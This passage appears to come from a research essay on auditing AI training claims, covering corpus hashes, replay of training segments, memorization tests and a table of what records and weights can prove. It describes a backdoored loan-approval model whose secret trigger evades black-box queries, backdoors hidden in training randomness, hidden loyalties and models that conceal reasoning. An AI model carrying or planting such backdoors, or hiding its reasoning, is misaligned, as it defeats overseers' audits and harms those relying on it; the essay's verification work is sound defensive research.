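Suppose the developer of the "clean" model planned for an audit. Before training, it published hashes of its corpus and its filter, and it derived the starting weights and data order from the corpus hash. The verifier first searches the corpus for every paper on its own list. It also runs a classifier to look for reworded papers and for virology lessons written by other models. If any turn up, the verifier asks for records of the models that wrote them.

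The verifier then regenerates the starting weights and replays the beginning of the run, to check that the developer didn't start from an older model trained on the papers. It also runs memorization tests, which take little compute, on every segment to check that the model trained on the clean corpus and to look for fabricated checkpoints.

The verifier checks all of the fine-tuning, replays as many pretraining segments as its remaining budget allows, and confirms that the last recorded weights match the published file. If the developer used deterministic software, even one undeclared paper in a replayed segment will change the result. But a partial replay would probably miss papers that the developer hid in a single segment. The verifier can therefore say that widespread undeclared training is unlikely, but not that the developer excluded every paper.

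Testing the model directly helps reduce the remaining doubt. The verifier asks the model virology questions, then fine-tunes it on a small amount of virology data and compares its learning speed with that of a similar model whose history is better established. If the supposedly clean model learns suspiciously fast, the verifier has a reason to replay more training segments.

If the developer refuses to cooperate, the publisher can test whether the model was trained on its papers, the owner of the older model can compare its weights with the new model's, and anyone with the model can ask it about virology. Any of these tests might produce evidence against the developer's claims, but if they all found nothing, the exclusion claim would remain unproven. The tests are worth running even when the developer cooperates, because the developer can't falsify the publisher's drafts or the older model's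 weights.

### Testing the model instead of its history

Someone could object that most of this effort addresses the wrong question, because a model harms people through what it does, not through how its developer made it. A model with a clean training history might still work out dangerous virology from permitted textbooks, and one trained on hazardous papers might have learned almost nothing from them. On this view, a verifier with a limited budget should spend it on testing what the model can be made to do.

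The objection is largely right about the virology claim. If strong tests show that the model can help someone make a pathogen, its developer should not release it, however good the records are. Behavioural tests should also count for more than records in judging whether safety training worked.

The objection is much weaker for behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a way to get any application approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any model. Someone who can only query the original and backdoored models could not feasibly find an input on which they differ without the secret key, so more queries would not help the bank. The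 backdoor can also survive further training. Inspecting the weights might reveal this backdoor, but not another kind that they hid in the random numbers used in training. A check on how the company trained the model could prevent both.

The auditing game suggests that records can also make direct tests more effective. Tests of behaviour cannot check whether a developer followed a rule about the training process, such as a compute limit.

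The table gives the main evidence for each claim and what the verifier would still have to assume.

| Claim | Developer's records | Finished weights alone | What memorization tests add | What the verifier still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute stayed under a limit | Establish the compute of declared runs | Give the number of weights and a rough guess at the compute | Very little, because they catch overstated training | No hidden run took place on untracked chips |
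| The developer excluded hazardous data | Strong support if replay is exact and covers every stage | Can reveal hazardous knowledge, but not where it came from | Can refute the claim, but not confirm it | The filter works, and no other text teaches the same things |
| The declared safety training took place | Strong support, often through a complete replay | Show how the model behaves, but not why | Good evidence that fine-tuning used the declared examples | The training worked, and nobody undid it |
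| Nobody trained in a backdoor or hidden loyalty | Exact, complete replay rules out undeclared data | May reveal some backdoors, but can't rule them out | Almost nothing for undeclared data | The declared data, code and random numbers are harmless |
| Training did not penalise or reward the written reasoning | Scoring code and logged inputs can settle direct effects | Can show that the model conceals things, but not the cause | Almost nothing | No indirect pressure affected the reasoning |
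| The model does not descend from a named model | An unbroken chain from random weights rules out every parent | Strong evidence, if the verifier has both models' weights | A test through an online service, if the older model's data order is available | Distillation doesn't count, and no new disguise defeated the test |
| The training data did not contain the test questions | A search finds exact copies in a complete record | Scores on published and secret questions can reveal inflation | Can show that the model trained on particular questions | Nobody reworded or translated the questions |
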